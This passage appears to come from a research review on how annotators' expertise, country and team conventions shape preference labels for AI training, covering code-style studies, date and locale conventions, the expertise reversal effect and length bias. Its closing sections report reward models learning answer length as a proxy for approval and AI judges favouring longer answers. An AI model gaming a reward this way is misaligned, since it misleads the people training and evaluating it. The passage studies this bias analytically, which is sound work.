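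An apparent difference between countries can come from language or pay. People who read in a second language or earn too little to take their time may guess more often. Suppose 80% of people in both countries prefer X, but half the labels from one country are random guesses. That country's figure falls to 65%, creating a 15-point gap with no difference in preference. Random guessing can't move a group past 50%, so it couldn't explain the experienced programmers' 40%. Researchers can help separate these effects by comparing countries that share a language, randomly assigning bilingual people to one language, and setting pay that is equally attractive in each country.

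All annotators should also label the same pairs. In one hate-speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found an apparent link between being Hindu and how people rated texts full of slang and misspellings. They concluded that the link arose because those texts had happened to go to more Hindu annotators.

Finally, people on a crowd-work platform may not represent their country. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom to compare 28 chatbot models, then weighted the results to match census figures. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but not for differences between older people who join such platforms and those who don't.

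Their study is still useful because it directly measured preferences between AI answers, and 71.5% of its conversations were requests for information. On average, an AI model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. But participants chose their own topics, so age groups may have preferred different models partly because they asked different questions. The statistical model also had no term for individual taste, even though people could take part more than once.

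### How much demographic traits explain

With labeler terms included, Maurer and colleagues found that no demographic trait on its own reliably predicted ratings in either of the two datasets they analysed in full. A developer could reasonably conclude from this that recording demographics isn't worth the trouble, but some combinations did matter. For example, older people's ratings depended more on whether a comment contained hateful words.

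In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested the objection on a larger scale by training a language model to predict 147,297 individual ratings from 2,614 people on five tasks, including politeness and offensiveness. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but adding an ID number for each person helped much more. For new people, the traits made almost no difference. The earlier gains came mainly from people whose unique combinations of traits effectively identified them. Similarly, in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), models with layers for real demographic groups did no better than models with shuffled groups.

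*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion using richer combinations of traits. On hate speech, its method scored 0.725 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 0.608 for a model that learned each annotator's labels without traits. On toxic comments, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543. But the study split its data by text rather than by person, and nearly everyone in the hate-speech test data was also in the training data, so the combinations of traits may also have served to identify individual annotators.

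This is a strong reason not to use age, gender or race to guess one person's judgment, but it is weaker evidence that groups don't differ, because a test of individual predictions can miss real group differences. If 70% of one group and 50% of another equally large group prefer X, guessing X for everyone is right 60% of the time, and knowing each person's group doesn't improve that. Even with the larger gap in the programming example, 80% and 40%, knowing the group would raise accuracy only from 60% to 70%.

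The objection also has little bearing on expertise, because these studies mostly recorded general education. A doctor and a lawyer may have equally advanced degrees, but they need different explanations of a blood test. The evidence on location is mixed. Maurer and colleagues split one dataset, which covered several countries, into halves and found no effect of country alone that appeared in both. But being from Egypt or China did matter in combination with other traits, such as age, economic status or moral views. Being from Egypt also mattered in combination with features of the text, such as its length.

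*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined labels of sexism in tweets and attributed 92% of the variation to the tweets themselves. It also found that annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. Both findings can be true because the gap between the groups is smaller than the typical variation between tweets. On the usual scale for such models, the 92% implies that tweets vary with a standard deviation of about 6.2 in log-odds, while an odds ratio of 0.06 is a shift of 2.8. An annotator's location would barely affect the label on a blatantly sexist or clearly harmless tweet, but it could reverse the label on a borderline one.

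According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, demographics are less consistent predictors on tasks that aren't very socially charged, such as judging whether words have similar meanings. The same is probably true of age or gender in judgments about code. But the correct answer to a legal question depends on location, and a reader's expertise affects whether they can understand an explanation. Developers should therefore record the specific fact that could change the answer, such as where someone rents a home or whether they can read Python, rather than rely on broad demographic categories.

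### Separating unreliable labelers from real group differences

A minority group can look careless simply because it disagrees with the majority. Older methods for assessing labelers, such as one called MACE, assume that each item has one correct label, so a careful member of a minority group can get a low reliability score. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, introduced a method that allows one correct label per group. The probability that labeler j, who belongs to group k, gives label ℓ to item i is:

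$$P(A_{ij} = \ell) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}\{\ell = T_{ik}\} + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(\ell)$$

NUTMEG jointly estimates the group's correct label T_ik, the labeler's reliability θ_j, and ξ_j, which describes how that labeler guesses when not answering properly. Labelers who often disagree with their own group get a low θ_j, so their labels count for less. Labelers who agree with their own group but disagree with the other keep a high θ_j, and the method infers a different correct label for each group.

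Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data in which 150 labelers belonged to an 80% majority or a 20% minority and each item had five labels. NUTMEG's reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. In a second simulation, five labels per item were enough to recover a group's labels with 92% accuracy if the group made up 30% of labelers, but a group that made up 10% needed more than 15 labels per item. With five labelers chosen at random, about 59% of items would have nobody from a 10% group, so recruiting more people from that group is more efficient than adding labels from randomly chosen people.

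NUTMEG overestimated group disagreement when real disagreement was very rare, as is likely in a large set of coding or factual prompts. It also assumes that all reliable members of a group agree, so it treats individual taste as unreliability. In the stack-trace example, it would tend to infer X for beginners and Y for experienced programmers, then count the choices of the other 20% of beginners and 40% of experienced programmers as errors.

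On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes or on all individual labels, but they had no significant advantage in predicting offensiveness ratings. The offensiveness ratings came from the same dataset Maurer and colleagues had analyzed, where demographic effects disappeared once they accounted for individual labelers. There may therefore have been little group difference for NUTMEG to detect.

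### What reading behaviour adds

Records of how annotators read can help show whether they rushed or hesitated. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset built with an interface that blurred all text except where the reader placed the mouse. The study recruited 300 crowd workers, and three people labeled each of 1,000 preference pairs. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

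Workers re-read text in 54% of trials, and this was more common among those who agreed with each other. Those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often and read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315). De Langis and colleagues suggest treating repeated re-reading as a possible sign of low confidence and abnormally fast reading as a possible sign of poor quality. Since re-reading was more common among workers who agreed, switching between answers seems a better sign of doubt.

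These differences are too small to justify discarding any single label. A developer could instead check whether a gap between groups remains after removing the fastest readers. The speed cutoff should be set separately for each language group, because PreferRead's workers were all native English speakers, and people reading in a second language may be slower without being less certain.

The workers also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially those of the answers they rejected. If an answer gives the US rule first and other countries' rules at the end, a reader elsewhere may reject it before reaching the part that applies to them. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of both answers, which would help prevent this.

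## Checking coding tasks for differences in style and local convention

Two programs can pass the same unit tests and still differ in how many comments they have, whether they use one long function or several short ones, how easy they are for a colleague to follow, their variable names and the libraries they need. Even so, the case for a single best answer is stronger in coding than in the other supposedly objective domains, because a developer can run both answers and see which one works.

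Tests can measure speed, but they can't show whether typical or worst-case speed matters more. Some programs are fast on typical inputs and very slow on rare ones, while others avoid the worst case but need longer code. For example, a program can find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, or by repeatedly dividing and keeping the remainder. For 12 and 18, subtraction needs only two steps. For 1,000,000 and 1, it needs 999,999, whereas division needs one. If the subtraction function works by calling itself, Python will by default stop it with an error after about 1,000 nested calls. Both methods would pass a test suite of small numbers. Which one is better depends on the numbers the program will handle, and prompts often don't specify them.

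### Preferences between working programs

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, studied the choices that remain when both programs work. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs, each pair solving one problem in two ways that differ on one of four axes:

| Axis | Share of pairs | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
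| Commenting | 26% | Comment lines divided by all lines |
| Modularity | 24% | Functions and modules divided by all lines |
| Complexity | 35% | How running time and memory grow with the input |
| Readability | 15% | A score combining features such as line length and number of loops |

For the commenting and modularity pairs, a small language model rewrote a human-written program in the opposite style, and the researchers reviewed the result. One heavily commented program includes a comment saying that the function returns 0 if n is 1, directly above the line that does this. Someone who rejected that version may have disliked those particular comments rather than comments in general. Humans wrote both programs in each complexity and readability pair.

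The 73 raters had computer science degrees and software engineering experience, and all had passed a qualification test. Each pair of programs went to three raters, who scored it from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. The interface showed them how the two programs differed.

The experts disagreed a great deal. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, from 1.49 for readability to 1.93 for commenting. Two people picking whole numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average. People with firm but opposite tastes would also differ widely, so the experts were not necessarily careless. Their ratings also had something in common, since the ratings of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with them.

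Some of the disagreement may come from unstated context. The 25 software engineers in a separate survey generally agreed that choices on all four axes depend on company or project requirements. Raters were given no project for the pairs, so each had to imagine one.

Mokhova and colleagues then tested whether 13 language models had stable preferences of their own. In the text-versus-code test, a model chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between the two programs described. In the order-swap test, the researchers swapped the order of the two options and checked whether the model still chose the same one.

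The two scores need to be read together, because a model that always answers "A" will have matching text and code choices every time but fail every swap. Qwen3-8B came close to this. Its text and code choices matched 90% of the time, but it never kept its choice after a swap. gpt-5-mini, which the paper labels GPT-5, kept its choice after 63% of swaps, but its text and code choices matched only 25% of the time. Random choices would match about half the time, so gpt-5-mini often picked the opposite of the style it had endorsed. Putting both choices in one chat or adding worked examples changed the match rate little (21% and 29%). A developer therefore can't learn how an AI labeler will judge code comments by asking it how much commenting it prefers.

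Five of the models also rated the pairs on the experts' six-point scale. In this table, distance is the gap between a model's rating and the mean of the three expert ratings, averaged over all pairs. Divergence compares how often the model and the experts used each point on the scale, and is 0 when their frequencies match.

| Model | Text and code choices match | Same choice after swap | Distance from expert mean | Divergence from expert distribution |
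|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 25% | 63% | 1.85 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% | 1.49 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Llama3-70B | 68% | 55% | 1.54 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 49% | 13% | 1.89 | 0.72 |

The gpt-5-mini ratings had the most human-like distribution but nearly the worst accuracy on individual pairs. This is possible because the divergence score ignores which pair received which rating. Suppose experts strongly prefer the commented version of 50 programs and the plain version of 50 others. A model that got every pair backwards would still give 50 zeros and 50 fives, so its divergence would be 0 even though every rating was wrong by five points. A developer who checks only whether an AI labeler's distribution of ratings resembles the human one would miss these errors.

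The models' distances can't be compared directly with the experts' 1.74, because the paper computes disagreement differently for people and models. For people it averages the differences between pairs of raters, and for models it takes the distance from the human mean. Qwen3-Coder's lower score therefore doesn't show that it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other. If three experts give 1, 1 and 4, their pairwise differences are 0, 3 and 3, which average to 2. Their mean rating is also 2, so a model that answers 2 gets a perfect score of 0, though no expert gave that rating.

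A fairer human baseline is each expert's distance from the mean of the other two. With three ratings per pair, this distance must be between 75% and 100% of the pairwise score, which here means between 1.31 and 1.74. gpt-5-mini and DeepSeek-GRM were above this range, so they were further from the experts than the experts were from each other. Claude and Llama were within it, and Qwen3-Coder was slightly below it. This comparison still favours the models slightly, because they are compared with a mean of three ratings, which is steadier than a mean of two.

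The researchers also read 20 complexity pairs on which gpt-5-mini and at least one expert disagreed. In one pair, on finding the greatest common divisor, the model strongly preferred the subtraction method as simpler for everyday numbers, while one expert leaned towards the other program because the subtraction method would call itself too many times on a large input. Mokhova and colleagues describe this as a difference between average-case and worst-case thinking. The other two experts sided with the model, so it is hard to call either choice a mistake without knowing the inputs. In other pairs, the model's reasons were about readability or libraries, although the question was about running time and memory.

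The study shows disagreement between experts, but it doesn't establish a group-dependent preference. The researchers collected no demographic data on the 73 raters, so the results can't be broken down by experience or country. The 25 survey respondents did report their experience, but they rated statements about coding rather than the programs.

### Novices and professionals

The clearest numbers on experience come from *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 91 people each read three Python questions on a mock-up of the programming forum. Each question had three working answers, and participants rated every answer's helpfulness from 1 to 7. One answer had block comments on their own lines above the code, one had short inline comments beside it, and one had no comments.

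| Comments | Novices (30 people) | Experts (61 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 5.60 | 5.48 |
| Inline | 4.70 | 5.10 |
| None | 4.07 | 4.39 |

Novices preferred block to inline comments by 0.90 points and experts by 0.38. The difference between those gaps was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The statistical model accounted for some participants rating everything more generously than others, but not for differences in how much they liked block comments, so the result may be less certain than it looks. "Expert" meant only two or more years of programming, and many participants were students.

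Using a single label for both groups would lose little information here, because both put the three formats in the same order and a label based on the average would be the same for either. If we treat the ratings as independent and roughly bell-shaped, a novice would rate the block version higher about 65% of the time and an expert about 57%. A developer using the method in the previous section would need nearly 600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap from one label per person.

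Other evidence is thinner. *CodeStylist* (2026), which describes a feedback tool for programming students, cites research in which novices did not always prefer the same code patterns as experts. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) recorded what developers mentioned when they judged the readability of AI-generated code. Beginners and the most experienced group each mentioned code structure 12 times, out of 30 mentions in total. The middle group made five of the seven mentions of code length. These counts are too small to show a trend with experience.

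Some older studies found larger differences in what people do than in what they like. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reviews one in which experts put three times as many comments in header files, which describe what code offers to other programmers, as in the files containing the code itself, while novices did the reverse. In another, beginners were bad at recalling variable names that contained underscores, but they wouldn't necessarily reject a name because it was harder to remember.

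In the survey behind *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), programmers at three levels of experience showed no sign of differing on whether AI-generated code can be clean and well structured (p = 0.884). All three groups typically answered 4. The question was about AI-generated code in general, so the groups could still differ over two particular programs. Experience may have a stronger effect on how much explanation people want around the code, which is a separate question from the code's style.

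### Team conventions

Differences between teams are much easier to demonstrate, because many teams write their rules down. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 823 mandatory, machine-checkable rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source Python projects. Only 12 of the rules (1.5%) closely resembled a rule in another project. The true overlap is probably larger, because the comparison relied on shared words and would miss the same rule phrased differently.

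Some projects' rules contradict each other. The web framework Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a code change, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. Two labelers who disagree about such a message may have different projects in mind. The relevant group here is the project, which a labeler's country or years of experience would not reveal.

AI coding agents often broke such rules even when their code worked. Dang and colleagues gave four models 500 tasks and links to the relevant rules. The agents resolved over 80% of the tasks but violated 43.1% of the applicable rules. Putting the rules in a local file raised compliance by about nine percentage points, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. An AI labeler that sees just two code changes, without the project's rules, has less information than these agents had.

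Team conventions may also explain some of the disagreement between AI labelers and working developers. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared 13 AI judges with developers' choices between AI suggestions, using about 500 examples each of code completion, code editing and chat. The best judges were only 6 to 18 percentage points above chance, even after the researchers discarded verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. In completion and editing, the judges gave less weight to explicit, clear code than the developers did. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on context such as team conventions, which a developer considers when deciding whether to insert a suggestion.

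The study didn't test that explanation or compare groups of developers. On samples of 30 examples, the majority of a human panel agreed with the original developer 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. Excluding order-dependent verdicts, the best AI judge agreed with the developer 67% of the time on chat, so most of its shortfall there may be ordinary disagreement between programmers.

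### The date parser

National conventions can change whether a program is correct at all. W3C's *Date formats*, a guide from the web's main standards body, explains that the United States writes the month first, most of Europe the day first and Japan the year first. A request to parse 03/04/2026 may therefore mean 4 March or 3 April. These two Python tests both look reasonable:

```python
assert parse_date("03/04/2026") == date(2026, 3, 4)  # month first
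assert parse_date("03/04/2026") == date(2026, 4, 3)  # day first
```

No function can pass both an American developer's test suite and a British one. The American suite would label the month-first function "chosen" and the day-first function "rejected", and the British suite would reverse the labels. A more careful function that makes the caller specify the order would fail both suites, because the tests supply only the date. Like the answer that gave the drinking age for two countries, it could be rejected even if it were the most useful option overall.

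Existing tools have their own default assumptions. The Python library dateutil reads the first number in an ambiguous date such as 01/05/09 as the month unless the programmer changes a setting. By design, it returns a date even when the input is ambiguous. A GitHub issue about the data-analysis library pandas shows that, with the day-first setting on, dateutil reads 1/12/2012 as 1 December but 1/13/2012 as 13 January, because there is no thirteenth month. It can therefore read dates in the same column in different orders without any error message.

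This flexibility also makes the problem harder to catch in tests. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 144 have a day number of 12 or less, and 12 of those, such as 5 May, read the same both ways, which leaves 132 that change meaning. A flexible parser with the wrong setting gets the other 233 right, so a test with one randomly chosen date has only a 36% chance of exposing the problem. With five random dates, the chance is about 89%. A developer can do better by choosing an ambiguous date such as 3 April.

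The right date convention depends on the file, and the reader's country is only a clue to it. A British analyst may be working with a file from an American company. W3C makes a similar point about web pages, where the right format depends more on the language around the date than on the visitor's browser settings. If the prompt includes sample data, a labeler should look for a value such as 25/12/2026, which can only be day first. If it doesn't, the date order is unknown, and the labeler shouldn't label either function with confidence. W3C recommends writing the year first or spelling out the month, which helps people who are choosing a format but not someone who already has a file of dates written with slashes.

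Tests that enforce an unstated choice are common. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched two coding-agent benchmarks for tests that would reject a reasonable, correct solution. Two AI judges agreed that 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro had such tests. One of these tasks was to stop a date-selection widget from crashing when someone entered an enormous year. The test required the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", which the task description never mentioned.

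When an AI model loosened the tests on flagged Verified tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failing solutions passed. Some of these may still have been wrong, since 29% of failing solutions also passed when the model was forced to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. The 23% and 35% show that a developer can't assume a failed test means a worse answer, but they are not estimates of how often code depends on the reader's country, because most of the study's examples are details such as the wording of an error message or the order of a list.

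To check whether a label depends on convention, a developer can write a version of the test for each plausible convention and run both answers against every version. If the winner changes, the label is valid only for the convention it was based on, and the developer should store that convention with the label.

### Numbers, names and alphabetical order

Decimal marks cause the same problem as dates. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) gives the English forms 123,456 and 5.6789, which become 123.456 and 5,6789 in German. A German spreadsheet may therefore use "1.234" for one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. Python's standard conversion reads this as slightly more than one, a thousandfold error, and gives no warning. It rejects "5,6789", which is inconvenient but much safer. A test suite that contains only whole numbers below 1,000 would detect neither problem.

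Names are harder because there is no setting to switch. A function that takes the last word of a full name as the surname works for "Ada Lovelace", but it returns the given name for "Mao Zedong", because Chinese names put the family name first, and only half of the two-part surname for "Gabriel García Márquez". Some Indonesians have only one name. Knowing the user's country isn't enough, since a customer list in any large city can include all these kinds of names. An answer that uses separate name fields is better for most readers, even though the shorter function would score better on a simple test.

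Swedish alphabetical order places Ö after Z, so Zorn comes before Öberg, while German dictionaries treat Ö like O and put Öberg first. Python's default sort compares the numeric codes of characters, which happens to give the Swedish order for these two names. But it also puts Ä before Å, which is wrong in Swedish. A Swedish developer who tested only Zorn and Öberg would conclude that the default was correct.

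Models often fail to follow local conventions that nobody states. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding tasks in ten languages, including tasks on date formats, calendars and sorting. Native-speaking programmers wrote most of them. Each task left its local convention implicit, and the tests checked whether the model had followed it. The best of six models from the first half of 2026 passed 63.1% of attempts. The researchers selected task writers partly for their ability to challenge models, so failures would be less frequent in everyday work.

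Translating the instructions into English changed pass rates by no more than seven percentage points in the three languages tested. The difficulty therefore came mostly from the conventions and local data rather than from understanding the request. A developer who translates a coding prompt into English before giving it to an AI labeler should record where the prompt came from, since translation may remove the only clue to which convention the user expected.

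## Checking answer length and depth of explanation in technical help

Suppose a script crashes with "TypeError: 'NoneType' object is not subscriptable", and the stack trace points to the last line of this function:

```python
def greet(users, name):
    user = users.get(name)
    return "Hello, " + user["first_name"]
```

When the name isn't in `users`, `get` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and the last line fails. One answer gives a two-line fix to insert before the return:

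```python
    if user is None:
        return "Hello, guest"
```

Another answer has ten steps. It shows how to find the failing line in the trace, explains what `None` is and why `get` returned it, suggests printing `user` to confirm the cause, and ends with the same two lines, so the repaired function passes the same tests. But an experienced programmer has to read nine familiar steps here to reach the fix, while a beginner who gets only the two lines may not know where they go or how to avoid similar crashes.

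Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, but the data don't show whether the people who wanted more text knew less about the subject. Educational psychologists have studied that question since the 1990s.

### The expertise reversal effect

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance that helps novices can stop helping, or even slow people down, as they learn more. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains it through working memory, which limits how much information a person can consciously process at once. New information fills working memory quickly, but familiar information takes up much less room because long-term memory groups many details into a single unit.

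An experienced programmer may recognise "`get` returned `None`" as one familiar event. A beginner has to keep track of the lookup, the missing name, the returned value and the error message separately, and written steps make up for the knowledge they lack. An experienced programmer who reads the same steps has to match them to what they already know, which uses up attention without teaching them anything.

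Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller showed the reversal in 1998 with trainees who were learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some studied a diagram with explanations written into it and others studied the diagram alone. The researchers then trained them intensively and repeated the comparison. At first, the explanations raised scores by 1.67 standard deviations on a test of operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on a fault-finding test. After the training, trainees did better with the diagram alone, by 0.44 and 0.88 standard deviations. The samples were small, with 17 novices and 30 trained participants, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable, but the direction reversed on both tests.

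The position of an explanation can matter as well as its length. In another experiment that Kalyuga reviews, readers got definitions of difficult words either above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth graders understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students understood it better with the glossary, presumably because they could ignore it more easily. Kalyuga notes that redundant material is especially likely to interfere when knowledgeable people can't avoid processing it. This suggests that ten steps after a two-line fix would bother an expert much less than ten steps before it.

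More knowledge doesn't always reverse the benefit of extra help. Worked examples of programs for relay circuits beat problem-solving practice by 0.90 standard deviations among novices and still had a small advantage of 0.23 after training. In a chemistry simulation, added pictures helped both novices and more advanced students when the material was complex enough. Kalyuga defines expertise narrowly, as fluency in one class of tasks. A programmer with 20 years' experience may therefore need the long answer when an error comes from an unfamiliar library.

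The latest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), combined 176 effects from 60 experiments. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers, people with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505, measured in standard deviations), while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned less with high support (d = −0.428). If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random novice with high support would outscore a random novice with low support about 64% of the time. Among more knowledgeable people, the one with low support would score higher about 62% of the time. These differences are useful, but many individuals will not fit their group's pattern.

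Malamed points out in *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies* that, in the same meta-analysis, helping novices mattered more than withholding help from experts. If these averages applied to a developer who could send only one version to a mixed audience, the high-support version would do more good than harm once novices made up about 46% of readers. The averages may not apply to chatbots, though, because the experiments measured learning, whereas someone with a broken script may only want it to run. "Support" also included teaching methods such as worked examples and task order, so the meta-analysis doesn't directly compare long answers with short ones.

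### How novices and experts respond to AI explanations

The experiment closest to the stack-trace example gives little support to the idea that beginners need more text. *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) asked 103 people to repair a short Python program within three attempts. Each person saw either Python's own error message, a concise rewrite by a language model that hinted at the repair, or a longer rewrite that also explained the likely cause and how to reason about it. The study classified participants by their score on a debugging quiz, and also used years of Python experience for those with middling scores.

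| Error message | Novices who fixed the program | Experts who fixed the program |
|---|---|---|
| Python's own message | 46% | 68% |
| Concise rewrite | 54% | 82% |
| Longer explanation | 42% | 90% |

Under the expertise reversal effect, the longer explanation should help novices most. In this sample, novices made slightly fewer repairs with the longer explanation, and experts made more. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 12 or 13 novices per message, the standard error of the difference for novices is about 20 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit for them. Moraru and colleagues suggest that extra reading can burden someone who is still struggling to understand the code.

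Participants found the concise rewrite clearer and less demanding than Python's own message, while experts found the longer one more verbose. Neither rewrite reliably improved repairs, but a preference label would record only the impressions. Participants rated only the message they saw, so the study doesn't show which version each group would have chosen from a pair.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, found a similar gap between ratings and learning. They taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit using as few tests as possible. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from feedback alone, 62 also received detailed explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. In the planned analysis, they found no significant difference between the three groups.

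An exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did well on their first attempt gave a different result. Among them, those given the short explanations outperformed those given feedback alone by 1.08 standard deviations and those given the AI explanations by 0.97. This fits the expertise reversal effect, although a good first attempt is a crude measure of expertise and exploratory results often fail to replicate.

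AI judges would have predicted these outcomes poorly. On two earlier teaching tasks, they scored the AI explanations above older hand-written ones. They criticized the older explanations for lacking context and depth, even though those explanations had helped people learn. The judges used the short explanations from the circuit experiment as reference answers, so the study doesn't show them choosing a long explanation over those.

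Other studies adapted or measured the level of an answer, which includes its terminology and complexity as well as its length. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. For each question, they stated their own expertise and rated both a standard answer and one adapted to that level. The adapted answers averaged 4.36 out of 5 and the standard ones 3.71. This is good evidence that people like answers written for their level. The evidence is much weaker for experts, because students called themselves novices on 651 questions (51%) and experts on only 45 (4%). The chatbot also received extra writing instructions for the adapted answers, which may have improved them for everyone. Giving some students answers written for the wrong level would help to separate the effect of these instructions from the effect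 of matching the reader's level.

Evidence from everyday use complicates the advice to keep things simple for novices. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate the expertise of users and answers in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of them, and users at every level of expertise had higher estimated satisfaction with such answers. The average satisfaction score was negative even when an answer was only one level below the user. Larger mismatches went with lower satisfaction on complex tasks (a correlation of −0.29), but there was hardly any relationship on simple ones (−0.04).

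These results are correlations, and a model estimated both satisfaction and expertise. More accurate answers may both look more expert and please everyone. An expert-level answer can also be short, so the study doesn't show that novices want longer answers. It suggests that writing below the reader's level is a bigger risk than writing above it. A developer who shortens answers for beginners by cutting substance could make them worse for everyone.

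Beginners' ratings alone can't show whether an answer has the right length and depth either. In Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, programmers with one year of experience gave consistently high ratings to AI explanations of program faults. But according to the same study, models sometimes explain so much that they obscure the fault. Beginners may be less able to notice when this happens.

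Together, the experiments support checking answer length by expertise, but they don't justify a rule that novices get ten steps and experts get two lines. The case against over-explaining to experts is somewhat stronger than the case for giving novices long answers. For novices, a concise answer that explains the cause may work better than a very short or very long one.

### Length, directness and culture

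Culture should be checked separately, because a reader's country is a poor guide to how well they understand a stack trace. There is much less direct evidence about culture. PRISM and Community Alignment both record where annotators live, but they focus on differences in values rather than on how long or direct an answer should be.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had edited to express different values, such as secular or traditional ones. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the values expressed by 21 language models answering in English matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The researchers then built the Community Alignment dataset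 from 233,319 comparisons collected in the same five countries, again using answers designed to express diverse values.

This is strong evidence that people in every country disagree about values. A developer can't use it to determine whether Indian programmers want more steps than French ones, because a person who chose the longer answer may have chosen it for its content. PRISM has the same limitation, since its conversations also focus on values and nobody varied length while keeping content fixed.

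Claims about national preferences for length or directness rest mostly on general theories of communication. The best known is the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between low-context cultures, where people tend to spell things out, and high-context cultures, where they leave more unsaid. The theory is about communication between people, so using it to set a chatbot's answer length by country would be guesswork. Someone used to leaving things unsaid might prefer a brief answer, or might want a detailed one because a machine doesn't share their background.

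Developers could get some initial evidence from Community Alignment by checking how often people in each country chose the longer answer and searching the written reasons, which accompany 44% of the annotations, for complaints about length. Comparing lengths within each set of answers would help, since the same content can take more words in one language than another. More than 2,582 sets have at least ten annotators, but ten people split evenly across five countries would be only two per country, too few to show a difference on any single prompt.

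A proper test would give people in several countries the same fix in a short and a long version, and separately vary how bluntly the answer points out the user's mistake. It should also record programming experience, because one country's annotators may include more beginners. The versions have to be made different deliberately, because independently sampled answers can be too similar. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers independently, only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values. When they asked one model to write four answers with diverse values together, 60% did. Similarly, if both answers are 400 words long, annotators can't show that they would prefer one of 40 words.

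### Length bias and length-controlled scoring

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are overrepresented among the "chosen" answers in preference datasets. Some of these choices are reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more information. But a reward model can learn that length predicts approval without learning when the extra text is useful. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites research in which a simple length-based reward reproduced much of the improvement from training with a reward model.

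AI labelers can be more biased toward long answers than people are. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken AI dialogues, the measured preference for longer answers was 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for human judges. This bias may serve expert readers worst, since *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) notes that experts disagree with AI judges more often than lay users do and prefer concise, precise language.

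Rubrics don't necessarily solve this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer. A ten-step answer can earn points for defining `None`, explaining `get` and suggesting a check, while few criteria take points away for telling an expert things they already know.

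*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure of length bias. It takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is the preferred one and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is preferred:

$$\text{Length bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{longer preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shorter preferred}}$$

If an AI labeler matches the human label on 90% of the first kind of pair and 60% of the second, its length bias is 30 percentage points. A score near zero means the labeler makes mistakes about equally often on both kinds of pair.

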